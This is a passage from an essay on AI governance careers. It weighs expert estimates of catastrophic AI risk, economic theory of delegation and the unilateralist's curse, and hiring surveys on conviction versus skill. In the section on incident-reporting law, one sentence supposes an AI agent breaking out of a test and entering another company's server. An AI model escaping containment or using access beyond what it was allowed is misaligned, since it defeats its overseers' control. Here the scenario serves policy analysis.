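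The easier half of the premise is that the outcome is still open. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) states that "nothing about the future of AI is inevitable", although its contributors disagreed on questions major and minor. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a three-round study of 272 AI experts, suggests how much experts think policy can change. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continued as usual. If governments and companies took pragmatic precautions, the number fell to five, including weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion. A single bad year of cyberattacks might meet the financial test, so these estimates are weak evidence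 about extinction. The experts were also judging precautions that nobody has yet tested at scale.

Estimates of the worst outcomes vary widely. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of about 18% for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from a median of 5% in 2023. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of them said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more, and concludes that there is no expert consensus for an outsider to trust. A Swedish newspaper found a similar split when it questioned 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Three mathematics professors at one university in Gothenburg put the risk of such an outcome before 2050 at 60 to 80%. Others considered it low,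 and others still thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

Some of the most alarming estimates come from people who build or have built AI systems. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his personal view and that he rated the risk from today's models as low. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance did not seem unreasonable, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. The researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control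 "in the very near term", as quoted by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

These people know the systems better than anyone, but those who speak publicly may be unusually worried, and people who think AI could end the world have more reason to go into AI safety. Forecasters from outside the companies have been less worried. Those in an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. That figure covers only extinction, whereas the AI Impacts question also included humans permanently losing power, so part of the difference comes from the definitions.

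Hanania's point is an objection to deferring to "the experts" for a number. It is a much weaker objection to the third premise, which requires only a real chance of very different outcomes. One of his readers replied that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy, since in either case the aim should be to make it many times smaller. That is probably right for a whole society, but someone choosing between careers might consider a 17% chance high enough to enter the field and a 2% chance too low.

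The philosopher William MacAskill, though a longtermist, has raised a different kind of objection. He has doubted that we live at the most influential time in history. If humanity lasts for a very long time, there will be an enormous number of other centuries, and it would take strong evidence to show that ours is the most influential. Karnofsky answers that every view of our position is strange. Even if humanity begins to spread through the galaxy only 100,000 years from now, we still live in the tiny sliver of time before it does, and economic growth at today's rate is recent and cannot continue for long. This weakens the presumption that our century is ordinary, but it does not show that this century is more decisive than the next one, to which the same reasoning would apply equally well. The third premise does not require that, because AI can be a defining issue of the century even if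 some later century matters more.

David Thorstad, another philosopher, asks how much it is worth to survive one dangerous century if more dangerous ones follow. Suppose each century humanity survives has value v, and each carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) / r.

If the risk r is 20% in every century, the future is worth four centuries. Removing all the risk from this century alone raises that to five. If r is 1%, doing the same raises the value from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century whatever r is. So a person who thinks the world is very dangerous and will stay so cannot also claim that a century of safety is worth an astronomical amount.

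The claim could still hold if the danger falls sharply once humanity has got through the transition to advanced AI. Karnofsky's highly stable civilisations would reduce the danger in this way if they were good and lasted. That is one of the most speculative parts of his case, and most of the astronomical value now depends on it. Thorstad's argument is much less of a problem for people who, like Alexander and Nanda, count mainly the living and their children, because they never relied on the far future to argue that the risk is important.

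### Whether one more person still makes a difference

Dafoe could reasonably call AI governance "relatively neglected" in 2020, given the eight institutions Brundage had counted and the handful of people Todd knew of. Karnofsky complained in 2021 that there was not even a "field of AI forecasting". By 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute was surveying its panel every month, and the study of 24 risks had participants in 37 countries. The study's 272 experts included AI researchers and technologists as well as policy advisers and governance specialists, so the figure does not measure the size of the AI governance field, but it does show that expertise on AI's risks has spread well beyond the small circle Todd described.

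Political attention has grown as well. Britain's prime minister hosted a summit on the risks of advanced AI in November 2023, and heads of government now address the subject directly. The L.A. Times describes policymakers "from Washington to Sacramento" hurrying to introduce safeguards. An AI Policy Institute poll cited by NDTV found that 83% of Americans favoured regulating AI or slowing its development. It would now be false to claim that nobody else cares about the problem.

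Attention to AI, however, is different from competent work on it, and may increase the need for that work. A president who has decided to negotiate over AI needs advisers who know what an inspector could verify in a data centre. In the AI Impacts survey, 72% of the researchers wanted more work on AI safety. This suggests that many people close to the field think it is still too small, though it doesn't show how many of the additional people should work in governance. Thousands of officials might also be discussing AI while very few study a particular question, such as how two rival countries could check each other's compliance with a limit on AI training.

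Dafoe uses the history of nuclear weapons to argue that individuals can matter even after heads of government take over. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the danger of an arms race. But when the United States and the Soviet Union discussed international control in 1945 and 1946, much depended on who was involved and on details nobody could have known in advance. The most serious plan needed the technical brilliance of people such as Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves almost stopped it, and Bernard Baruch, who had to present it, altered it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concludes that a field should prepare experts who can adapt to circumstances and have the trust of those in power. He estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than the written results, such as the expertise and credibility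 researchers gain.

This is a good reason to think that an unusually well-placed person can matter in a crowded field. But the plan for international control failed, and it is hard to know whether a better advocate would have succeeded or whether any plan would have failed because of Soviet-American rivalry. The example of Oppenheimer and Baruch is also weak evidence about how much one more junior analyst would matter.

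### From an important issue to a career

Even if all four premises are true, it does not follow that a given reader should work in AI governance, because that decision depends on three quantities that can vary separately. Importance is how much better the world would be if people handled the issue well. The value of one more worker is how much of that improvement an additional person would bring about. Personal fit is how much better or worse a particular person would be at the work than a typical recruit.

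Importance can stay high while the value of an additional worker falls. Suppose, as a simple model, that the good a field does grows with the logarithm of the number of people in it, so that

V = k ln N,

where k stands for the importance of the issue and N for the number of workers. One more worker then adds about k/N. If the field grows from 20 people to 2,000, each newcomer adds a hundredth of what she would have added at the start. If the issue has become ten times as important in the meantime, she still adds only a tenth as much. Real fields do not follow the curve so neatly. The first few people may achieve little until they have colleagues, journals and someone in government who answers their calls, and Dafoe counts the ability to take on and train junior staff among the benefits of research. But an early entrant's reasons for joining do not automatically pass to someone who applies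 a decade later for a job with 300 other candidates. If the employer would otherwise have hired someone almost as good, her contribution in that post is only the difference between them.

Fit can outweigh the other two quantities. A doctor who specialises in tuberculosis might believe that AI is ten times as important a problem. Suppose an additional worker of average ability would solve a fifth as large a share of the AI problem as of the tuberculosis problem, and the doctor would be a quarter as effective in policy as in medicine. She would then do half as much good by moving to AI policy as by staying in medicine (10 × 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/2), even if she is entirely right about AI. A lawyer who already drafts technology regulations might hold the same views and reach the opposite conclusion.

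People who agree about the danger choose different work. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports some of their answers. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, said he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduces the risks. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Both consider the issue extremely important, so they must disagree about where people like them can help. Palisade admits that the interviews are not a representative sample, and people can easily find noble reasons for keeping a well-paid job or leaving one they dislike.

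Karnofsky ended his series with a "Call to Vigilance" rather than a call to action, and did not tell readers to change careers. He thought that many possible actions could make matters better or worse, and that it was hard to tell which. He advised convinced readers to take whatever "robustly good actions" they could and otherwise put themselves in a position to act later. He has since taken a job designing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling the risks of its models, according to the page for the podcast episode *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)*. A student might prepare to act later by learning statistics, working for a legislator, or spending a few years at a regulator that has little to do with AI.

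## The argument for requiring conviction

In 2021, Luke Muehlhauser led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, the funder where Zabel worked (it announced its new name on 18 November 2025; Coefficient Giving, 2025). In a post for other effective altruists, he explained why the foundation had been unable since about 2015 to spend money on the field as fast as it wanted. That difficulty gave him reason to think hard about who is suited to the work. He was writing about grants and did not propose an entry requirement for careers, but he gave the reason that Todd's review left out.

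### What held the funder back

Very few people were sympathetic to longtermism, and even fewer also had the skills and experience to work on AI governance. Muehlhauser guessed that a few thousand people in the world would call themselves primarily longtermist. He started from an estimate of about 6,500 active effective altruists and a survey in which 40% of effective altruists chose the long-term future as their top cause, which implies about 2,600 people. For comparison, about 700,000 Americans had registered to vote as Libertarians.

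This shortage mattered largely because the foundation could not tell other people what to do. It lacked strategic clarity, meaning knowledge of which intermediate goals are worth pursuing. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* defines an intermediate goal as more specific than reducing the existential risk from AI accidents, but less specific than a particular project. In global health, developing a better malaria vaccine would be an example. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals for AI with experienced longtermists, and found very little agreement on which ones would do more good than harm. They did not even agree on whether faster or slower progress in AI would make a catastrophe less likely.

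A funder who doesn't know which goals help can pay for research to find out. Muehlhauser had tried, but few longtermists were available to do it, and he found it hard to define projects that would still be useful if people with a different outlook did them. Occasionally this was because the details were too dangerous to share, but more often, he thought, it was because people approach a question differently depending on what they want the answer for. Suppose a funder asks two economists to study the supply of advanced chips. One looks at how shortages affect prices and growth. The other asks whether so few factories make the chips that governments could keep track of everyone able to train a dangerous system. Both reports might be excellent, but only the second would help the funder choose a goal.

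Each difficulty ruled out a way of working around the others. If the foundation's goals had been clear, it could have hired competent strangers. If there had been plenty of longtermists, it could have trusted them to work out goals as they went. If research projects had been well defined, it could have paid outsiders to make the goals clearer.

### When nobody can write down the task

Economists have studied a general form of this problem, in which one person, the principal, wants something done and another, the agent, does it. If the principal can describe the task in advance and check the result, the agent's opinions hardly matter. A bricklayer, for example, can build a house well without liking it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), an introduction to the work of the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, describes contracts in which the parties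 cannot specify in advance what to do in every situation. These incomplete contracts have to settle who has the right to decide when the parties disagree. An agent with that right will use it to pursue her own goals, so the principal has to care what those goals are.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the information. A senator can reject any clause of an AI bill, but if only her staffer understands the technical definitions, he has real authority over them. They find that an agent with more real authority shows more initiative, while the principal loses some control. Likewise, a funder who pays experts to explore a new field gets more initiative from them but loses some control over their work.

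A funder also cannot easily regain control by paying for results. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that rewarding the part of a job that is easy to measure can draw effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for instance, may spend too little time on creativity. In AI governance, a funder can count reports, meetings with officials and laws passed, but not the catastrophes prevented. A fixed salary avoids this distortion, but then the worker has to be guided by her own concern for the outcome.

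Prendergast's *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004) applies similar reasoning to public offices, where pay rarely depends on performance. Managers rely on their staff's own motives and on occasional checks, often prompted by a complaint. If an official wrongly denies a family a benefit, the family will complain, and managers may discover the mistake. A badly chosen goal for AI governance might produce no complaint for decades, so the worker's motives have to make up for the missing check.

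This supports the ally principle described in *Delegating to Enemies* (Gersen and Vermeule, 2012), under which a principal will, other things being equal, delegate more to agents who share her preferences. Firms seem to behave this way to some extent. *Incomplete Contracts and the Internal Organization of Firms* (Aghion, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2013) reviews the evidence and finds that shared preferences, which researchers measure roughly by trust, help explain how much authority firms delegate. A funder who cannot say exactly what she wants should therefore look for people who share her goals.

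The theory does not imply that more agreement is always better. Gersen and Vermeule argue that principals sometimes do best to delegate to people who disagree with them, or whose preferences they do not yet know. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao 2023) models an agent who has to spend effort to learn the facts. The principal benefits from forbidding the decisions closest to the one the agent would favour if he learned nothing, because this gives him a reason to investigate. Under some conditions, she prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one. Prendergast concludes that a tax inspector should be somewhat hostile to taxpayers, because the guilty gain so much from a careless inspection. By the same reasoning, someone who tests AI models for a regulator might do the job better if she is more suspicious of the developers than the regulator is. That would be a reason to hire worried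 people as testers, though for their suspicion rather than their agreement with their employer.

The condition "other things being equal" also sets aside differences in skill. Formal models of legislative delegation yield the ally principle when agents can be sure of carrying out the policies they choose. A graduate who shares all her employer's aims but does not know how a committee works cannot be sure of that.

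The ally principle is about what agents want, whereas conviction about AI is largely a belief about what will happen. A civil servant might want humanity to survive as much as Muehlhauser does but put the risk from AI at 1%. She could still work from a higher estimate, just as a military planner prepares for wars he does not expect. This works well if someone can give her the estimate and a question to apply it to, but less well if her job is to notice problems nobody has thought of, because she would have to keep asking what a more worried person would see.

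### Who received the grants

Muehlhauser conceded that the vast majority of his AI governance grants had paid for work by people who, as far as he knew, were not sympathetic to longtermism and might never have heard of it. Critics of the requirement can cite this. Good grants of this sort had also been hard to find. But he wrote that if he knew more about which goals to pursue, he could fund more people who were pursuing them effectively, whether or not they were longtermists.

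The concession shifts the requirement from the person who does the work to the person who chooses its goal. Muehlhauser chose the goals for his grantees. He thought a few goals were clearly worth pursuing, including some technical research on AI safety and wider awareness of how hard it is to be sure that a complex AI system is safe and secure. People can pursue either without a view about the far future. He also suggested that newcomers answer narrow questions that someone more experienced had identified as important, even if the newcomers did not fully understand why. He had found CSET's work on semiconductor supply chains among the most informative research, and a researcher's views on extinction do not affect the accuracy of a map of who makes chipmaking equipment.

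His test was also narrower than his argument required. He counted people sympathetic to longtermism, but a funder needs someone who will aim at the same outcome without instructions. Nanda, who works on AI safety but isn't a longtermist, would meet that need.

### An illustration

Invented numbers show how the clarity of goals can settle which of two people is more useful. Suppose a worker has to choose between an option that helps and one that does equal harm. Let q be the chance that she picks the helpful one, and s her effectiveness, meaning how much she changes things whichever she picks. She adds s with probability q and takes away s with probability 1 − q, so the expected value of her work is

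sq − s(1 − q) = s(2q − 1).

A skilled sceptic might be twice as effective as a novice who is convinced that AI matters greatly for the long run, but less likely to choose well.

| | Effectiveness (s) | q, unclear goals | Value, unclear goals | q, clearer goals | Value, clearer goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convinced novice | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Skilled sceptic | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

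While goals are unclear, the novice's work is worth twice as much as the sceptic's. When goals become clearer, each is 20 percentage points more likely to choose well, but the sceptic gains more and overtakes the novice because she is better at carrying out her choice. If q, the chance of choosing well, falls below one half, greater skill does more harm. At a q of 0.45, a persuasive lobbyist with an effectiveness of 0.6 has a value of −0.06, while a lobbyist who is half as effective has a value of −0.03.

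While goals are unclear, a person who is both convinced and skilled would have a value of 0.24, higher than either the novice or the sceptic. The choice between those two arises because people with both qualities are scarce, which was Muehlhauser's first complaint. The result also depends heavily on how much conviction improves judgement. If the novice's q under unclear goals were 0.6 instead of 0.7, her value would drop to 0.06, no better than the sceptic's.

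### Convinced people disagree about what helps

Muehlhauser's own evidence suggests that the improvement may be small. The people who could not agree on goals were longtermists with years of experience. Suppose 100 of them answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether slower progress in AI would reduce the risk, and split evenly. Whichever answer is correct, 50 of them are right, so their average q on that question is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. For the average to reach 0.7, 70 of them would have to give the correct answer, which would be a clear majority. Muehlhauser thought there might be less agreement in 2021 than a few years earlier, perhaps because the number of experienced people had grown.

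A funder might still know which individuals reason well, and people can choose to work on questions where the answer is clearer. Some of the disagreement was also less alarming than it sounds. A reader who had helped governments with long-term planning told Muehlhauser that finding useful goals had not been difficult. One was to prepare people with influence over AI to make good decisions when it mattered, which led to specific policies such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy software. Muehlhauser answered that the field did not agree even on goals like this, though in some cases the doubters thought them unimportant rather than harmful.

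This suggests a more plausible benefit of conviction. It may keep people from spending years on policies that make no difference to the outcome they care about, even if it does little to help them tell whether a policy helps or harms. The illustration leaves this benefit out because it treats every wrong choice as harmful. Some of the benefit may also come from knowledge of the subject, which a sceptic can acquire by reading the same papers.

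### Accidental harm and the unilateralist's curse

A defender of the requirement might answer Todd's warning about accidental harm by arguing that people are most careful when they think a great deal is at stake. The illustration shows why care matters if we assume that a wrong choice does twice as much harm as a right one does good. The value of a worker then becomes s(3q − 2), which is positive only if q is above two thirds. With unclear goals, the convinced novice is now worth 0.03 and the skilled sceptic −0.21. On those numbers the field should turn the sceptic away, but it would also lose little by turning the novice away.

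Good intentions, however, are no protection against what Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on her own estimate of whether it would be good. Suppose the step has a true value V, which is negative, and each of N people estimates V with an independent random error. If even one estimate comes out positive, that person goes ahead. With F as the cumulative distribution of the errors, which gives the probability that an error is below a given size, the probability that somebody acts is

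P = 1 − F(−V)^N.

If the errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, one person alone would go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with twenty it is about 97%. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish and their estimates are right on average, because the person with the most favourable error takes the step.

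In 1859 Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia, and rabbits went on to overrun large areas of farmland. Many others could have imported them, and it took only one person who thought it harmless. In AI governance, one researcher could publish a dangerous technique as a warning, or one adviser could persuade a government that it is in a race, even if everyone else in the field thought it unwise.

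Conviction can make the problem worse. Someone who expects transformative AI within five years will feel that every month of delay does harm, and will be readier to act on her own estimate. Each new recruit who can act alone also adds one to N. Bostrom and colleagues propose remedies that depend on how people treat each other's judgement: people can share their evidence, defer to an institution or a majority vote, or, if they cannot communicate, act only on estimates well above zero. In one version of the model, the best cut-off for acting is 0.54 standard deviations for two people and 1 for four. American microbiologists decided collectively in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following year. A recruit who accepts being outvoted is safer in this respect than one who is sure that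 the future depends on her.

Bostrom and colleagues also describe a weakness of voting. People who think an initiative is bad may never acquire the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who have the means will be skewed in its favour. If a field admits only people who share a worry about AI, its votes on how to respond to that worry could be skewed in the same way.

This doesn't mean people should always hold back. An over-cautious official can also do damage, because the curse works in reverse when one party can block what everyone else wants, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks and whistleblowers have often done good, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to them, emphasizes that concession.

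### Keeping to the purpose

People who join a ministry or a company to work on one problem often end up working on another, because employers promote people who meet the employer's needs. Holmström showed in a 1982 model that workers early in their careers may work very hard even if their present pay does not depend on it, because good performance raises their future pay. That gives them a reason to do work that a future employer will notice. A young official choosing between helping with the minister's speech and writing an unrequested memo on how to verify a limit on AI training has good career reasons to choose the speech.

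Defenders of the requirement expect conviction to keep people to their purpose. Economists who model bureaucracies sometimes assume this too. *Contracts Offered by Bureaucrats* (Lawarrée, 2013) defines officials' "policy drift" so that it increases as their intrinsic motivation weakens. A definition is not evidence that motivated officials keep to their purpose, but the idea is reasonable. People in AI safety similarly worry that graduates of training programmes could take their new skills to a company racing to build more powerful systems.

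Drift would do the most damage to the kind of career Muehlhauser recommended. Since goals were unclear, he advised longtermists to consider building credibility over many years of dedicated service, so that they could help during what he called "AI crunch time", the period of the most important decisions. He guessed that if such a period comes before 2100, it will most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to fifteen years. People on this path do most of their good late, and only if they still care about the purpose. Suppose that each year 5% of those who still care about it stop. After fifteen years 46% would be left, compared with 74% if the rate were 2%. Both rates are invented to illustrate how a small difference in persistence adds up over a career.

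The requirement helps only if conviction at 22 predicts persistence at 37, and a person's views can change a good deal in between. If funders prefer applicants who are worried about AI, an applicant who becomes less worried also has a career reason to keep quiet about it. If the critical period for AI has already begun, as the shortest forecasts imply, people have fewer years in which to lose their commitment, which weakens the argument from persistence. A convinced novice would also have fewer years to learn the job, so experience would be more valuable.

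### Junior posts that lead to senior ones

An assistant who checks references this year may be choosing an organisation's research topics in ten years. Muehlhauser mentioned that people can gain authority over hiring as their careers advance, so one appointment may influence many later ones. In an online discussion, a former manager of a small AI safety group said an employer can either hire someone who doesn't share the group's outlook and severely limit their chances of promotion, or insist on a reasonable degree of agreement and an ability to understand strategy. He thought the first option might work for an accountant, but saw a risk that another organisation would later give someone hired this way a job they were unsuited to.

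This is a good argument for a small organisation that fills its senior posts from within, but a much weaker one for the field as a whole. If one junior employee in ten goes on to set strategy, a requirement at entry applies needlessly to the other nine. An employer could instead ask about conviction at the point of promotion, after years of seeing how the candidate reasons about AI. By then some candidates may have changed their minds, in either direction. But the organisation may also find that none of its experienced staff are suitable, and someone who misses a promotion because of her opinions will probably resent it. The argument hardly applies in a parliament or a ministry, because people in AI governance do not control promotions there.

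### Whether the goals have become clearer

The argument for conviction is strongest when nobody knows which goals to pursue, so its strength in 2026 depends on whether that is still true. Soon after Muehlhauser's post, Open Philanthropy tried to clarify the goals by commissioning the survey from Rethink Priorities. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities sent questions to 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 replied. It at first gave the results only to people who asked for them, and expected readers to follow a policy on sharing them. A newcomer without contacts in the field could easily have missed anything the survey clarified.

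Parts of the work have since become much easier to specify. Officials who draft rules against using controlled chips through the cloud know the purpose of their work, as do evaluators who test whether a model can help someone build a weapon. There is also some agreement about what deserves attention. Partnership on AI's *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026* lists priorities from the organisation's policy steering committee, and in the study of 24 kinds of risk, experts expected precautions to help.

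This sort of agreement does not guarantee strategic clarity. A member of the House of Representatives could have voted to close the cloud loophole simply to keep the United States ahead of China. A longtermist who fears a race between the two countries might support the bill, oppose it or be undecided. The vote made clear what the people drafting and enforcing the rule had to do, but it did not settle whether the rule makes a catastrophe less likely.

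Experts still disagree about some of the larger questions. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate technical research directions from a list of 105, because uncertainty about which would reduce risk most per extra dollar was part of what was holding back progress. Their survey covered research rather than policy, but a funder choosing between policy goals faces the same kind of uncertainty and usually has less chance to test the answer.

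For policy, the best recent evidence is a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, which asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected by 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that more than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% thought domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep up with AI. But the experts disagreed about who would be able to build the most advanced systems, with 46% expecting only a few actors and 54% expecting dozens of states and other groups. Only 10% answered near the middle of the scale, according to CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*.

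These forecasts lead to different goals. If only a few companies and countries can build advanced AI, an agreement among them with inspections of their data centres might cover most of the danger. If dozens can, inspectors will miss many of them, and governments may do better to spend the money protecting hospitals, power grids and laboratories against misuse. Brandt and Segal suggest that the split reflects a technical disagreement about whether better AI will keep requiring more computing power. A programme officer choosing between inspections and defences is still in roughly the position Muehlhauser was in during 2021. Being convinced that AI matters gives her a strong reason to look for the answer, but she also needs to understand the economics of computing power.

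## The argument for putting skill and experience first

Whichever goal that programme officer chooses, other people will have to turn it into a law that a legislature will pass, a regulator can apply and companies will obey. Those who would put skill first argue that the success of AI policy depends on how well such laws are drafted, negotiated and enforced. They add that few people do this work well, and that those who do can learn what they need to know about AI's risks after they start. If all three claims are true, an employer who has to choose should hire an experienced negotiator over a graduate who is convinced of long-term AI risk, and have the negotiator read about the risks on the job.

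### One rule, from idea to fine

The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. To come up with this simple idea, someone needs to know how AI could cause harm and what officials could do with a warning.

An analyst then has to work out who must report, to whom, how quickly, and what happens to the information. This requires knowing how the institutions work. If the reports go to an agency that cannot keep trade secrets, companies will tell it as little as possible.

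A lawyer drafting a law that requires AI developers to report incidents has to define "incident". Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test and gets into another company's server, but damages nothing. If the law counts only injuries and financial losses, the developer doesn't have to report the kind of warning the law was meant to collect. But the regulator may receive thousands of reports a week, and read very few, if the law covers everything unexpected that a model does. The drafter needs legal skill and enough technical knowledge to think of such cases in advance.

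The bill then has to be negotiated. Suppose the companies ask for fifteen days to report instead of three, and for the duty to cover only models already on sale. A negotiator who understands the subject will see that the longer deadline does fairly little harm, while the other change would exempt every accident during development. One who doesn't may agree to that exemption and get the bill passed with it included.

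People then have to apply the law. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 posts in 2027 with the office that enforces the AI Act. The duties it lists show how much work remains after a law is passed. Legal officers help to write the guidelines and codes of practice that tell companies what the law's general terms mean for them. Operations specialists sort incoming messages and notice missed deadlines. Technology specialists test models and watch the market, so they may spot an incident that a company has not disclosed. Paralegals organise the evidence. The office can demand documents, order a company to correct a problem and impose a fine, but a court may overturn the fine if the case file was badly kept.

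### Where the work gets stuck

According to 80,000 Hours' page on US government work, good ideas are often less of a bottleneck than implementation, which means getting the details right, handling the politics between agencies and drafting language that holds up.

A simple model shows why a bottleneck matters. Suppose a rule works only if every step goes well, and pᵢ is the chance that step i goes well when the earlier ones have. The chance that the rule works is then

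P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

and a small improvement in step i raises P at the rate P/pᵢ, which is largest for the weakest step. If four steps each have an 80% chance and enforcement has 30%, the rule works about 12% of the time. Better drafting, at 90%, would raise that to 14%. The same ten-point improvement in enforcement would raise it to 16%. A field full of people with ideas and short of people who can run an investigation should therefore look for investigators.

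The model fits the choice of idea less well. Bad drafting often changes little, but a harmful idea does more damage the better people carry it out. The argument therefore assumes that enough good ideas are ready to use. The organisers of a 2026 training programme for managers and other generalists, who had talked to about 30 senior leaders in AI safety, believed there were more such policy and technical ideas than governments and AI companies had the coordination and political will to carry out. Incident reporting is probably one of them, since it would be useful whether a few actors or dozens end up able to build advanced AI. Inspecting data centres is a less clear case, because its value depends on how many actors can.

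80,000 Hours opens its case for government work with an example that also complicates the argument. Congress passed major laws on the opioid epidemic in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising through 2022 because the laws mainly dealt with prescriptions, while illegally produced fentanyl was driving the increase. A superb drafter could have written flawless rules on prescriptions and still saved few of the people fentanyl killed. Someone also had to keep checking what people were dying of, and get the law changed when the cause changed. A defender of conviction would say that only people who care about the outcome keep checking, but an expert on drug markets might have done so because it was her job.

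The same page divides the skills for government work into three kinds. Subject expertise means knowing the basics of how AI systems work, what the current proposals are and where people disagree about them. Institutional knowledge covers which agency does what, how a bill passes and what is politically possible now. Relationship-building includes briefing people clearly and following up reliably. It matters because politicians don't have time to become experts on everything, so they depend on people they trust. Someone can have all these skills and still think an AI catastrophe is unlikely.

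Political skill also offers some protection against the accidental harm that worried Todd. 80,000 Hours warns that people can damage AI safety by tying it to one ideological camp, which makes it easier for opponents to dismiss. A newcomer who is certain of the danger and has never worked with the other party could easily make this mistake. Reversing a harmful government policy is also much harder than correcting a misguided think-tank report.

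### What employers say they lack

In interviews in 2023, a small number of people hiring for AI governance work at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies all said they wanted staff who could develop concrete proposals. Such people were scarce because the work requires both judging whether a policy would do more good than harm and working out exactly what an official or a company would have to do to carry it out. The AI companies also wanted people who could build agreement among colleagues, which takes social skill and a good understanding of how the company makes decisions. Some interviewees thought junior researchers put too much effort into learning who was doing what in AI governance, and too little into writing and into learning plain facts, such as what powers an institution has.

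Two years later, 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who ran AI safety organisations. Conor Barnes (2025) reports in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* that they had trouble finding people with policy experience, potential chiefs of staff, Mandarin speakers, and Europeans who knew the field.

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, talked to more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that their main difficulty was finding people who could lead work independently and who also "care deeply about AI risk". The ideal policy lead has worked directly with government, has a strong network and can turn technical research into a clear memo. She doesn't need years in AI safety, but she does need to be able to explain in her own terms why the work matters, and ideally to have made career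 choices that show she means it. The organisations look for people with a motive other than money partly because they have fewer than 50 staff and cannot match the salaries of large technology companies.

BlueDot recruits for its own free course, and the post ends by recommending 30 hours of it as a strong signal of motivation to employers. This recommendation has some independent support. According to 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, the leaders in the 2025 survey put BlueDot's courses at the top of their list when asked how people could prepare for a job in the field.

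Other accounts from 2025 and 2026, including *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers* (Clay, 2025), say that the field trains too many researchers and too few people to run things. The organisers of the generalist programme counted around 20 research fellowships, which they expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and about seven fellowships for everyone else, with some 300 places. They had also heard that an advert for a job outside research might attract hundreds of applications, but often five or fewer from people who met the core requirements of commitment to the mission, knowledge of AI safety and general competence.

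Those numbers could mean that skilled people are rare, or that employers are asking for an unusual combination. Suppose 300 people apply, a fifth of them meet each of three requirements, and meeting one makes a person no more or less likely to meet another. Only 300 × 0.2³ = 2.4 applicants will meet all three. If the employer stops requiring commitment, 12 will qualify. Some of the shortage of skilled staff may therefore come from the demand for conviction. A defender of that demand could reply that the other nine or ten would have done the job badly, and a count of applicants cannot show whether that is true.

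Employers disagree about which requirement to relax. In another set of interviews from 2026, with people from eight AI safety organisations, some put commitment first, reasoning that a committed person can pick up the knowledge later. Others put competence first, because they thought that anyone willing to apply at the field's salaries had already shown enough commitment and that further screening for it kept good people out.

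Nearly all these employers belong to a small community of organisations that exist to reduce the risks of AI, and some of their leaders may well have answered more than one survey. The surveys did not include people who hire for government, such as a senator's chief of staff or the head of a ministry's legal department, so they are good evidence of what it takes to get hired by a specialist nonprofit but much weaker evidence about the government jobs where most of the drafting and enforcement happens.

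### Learning about AI, and learning to govern

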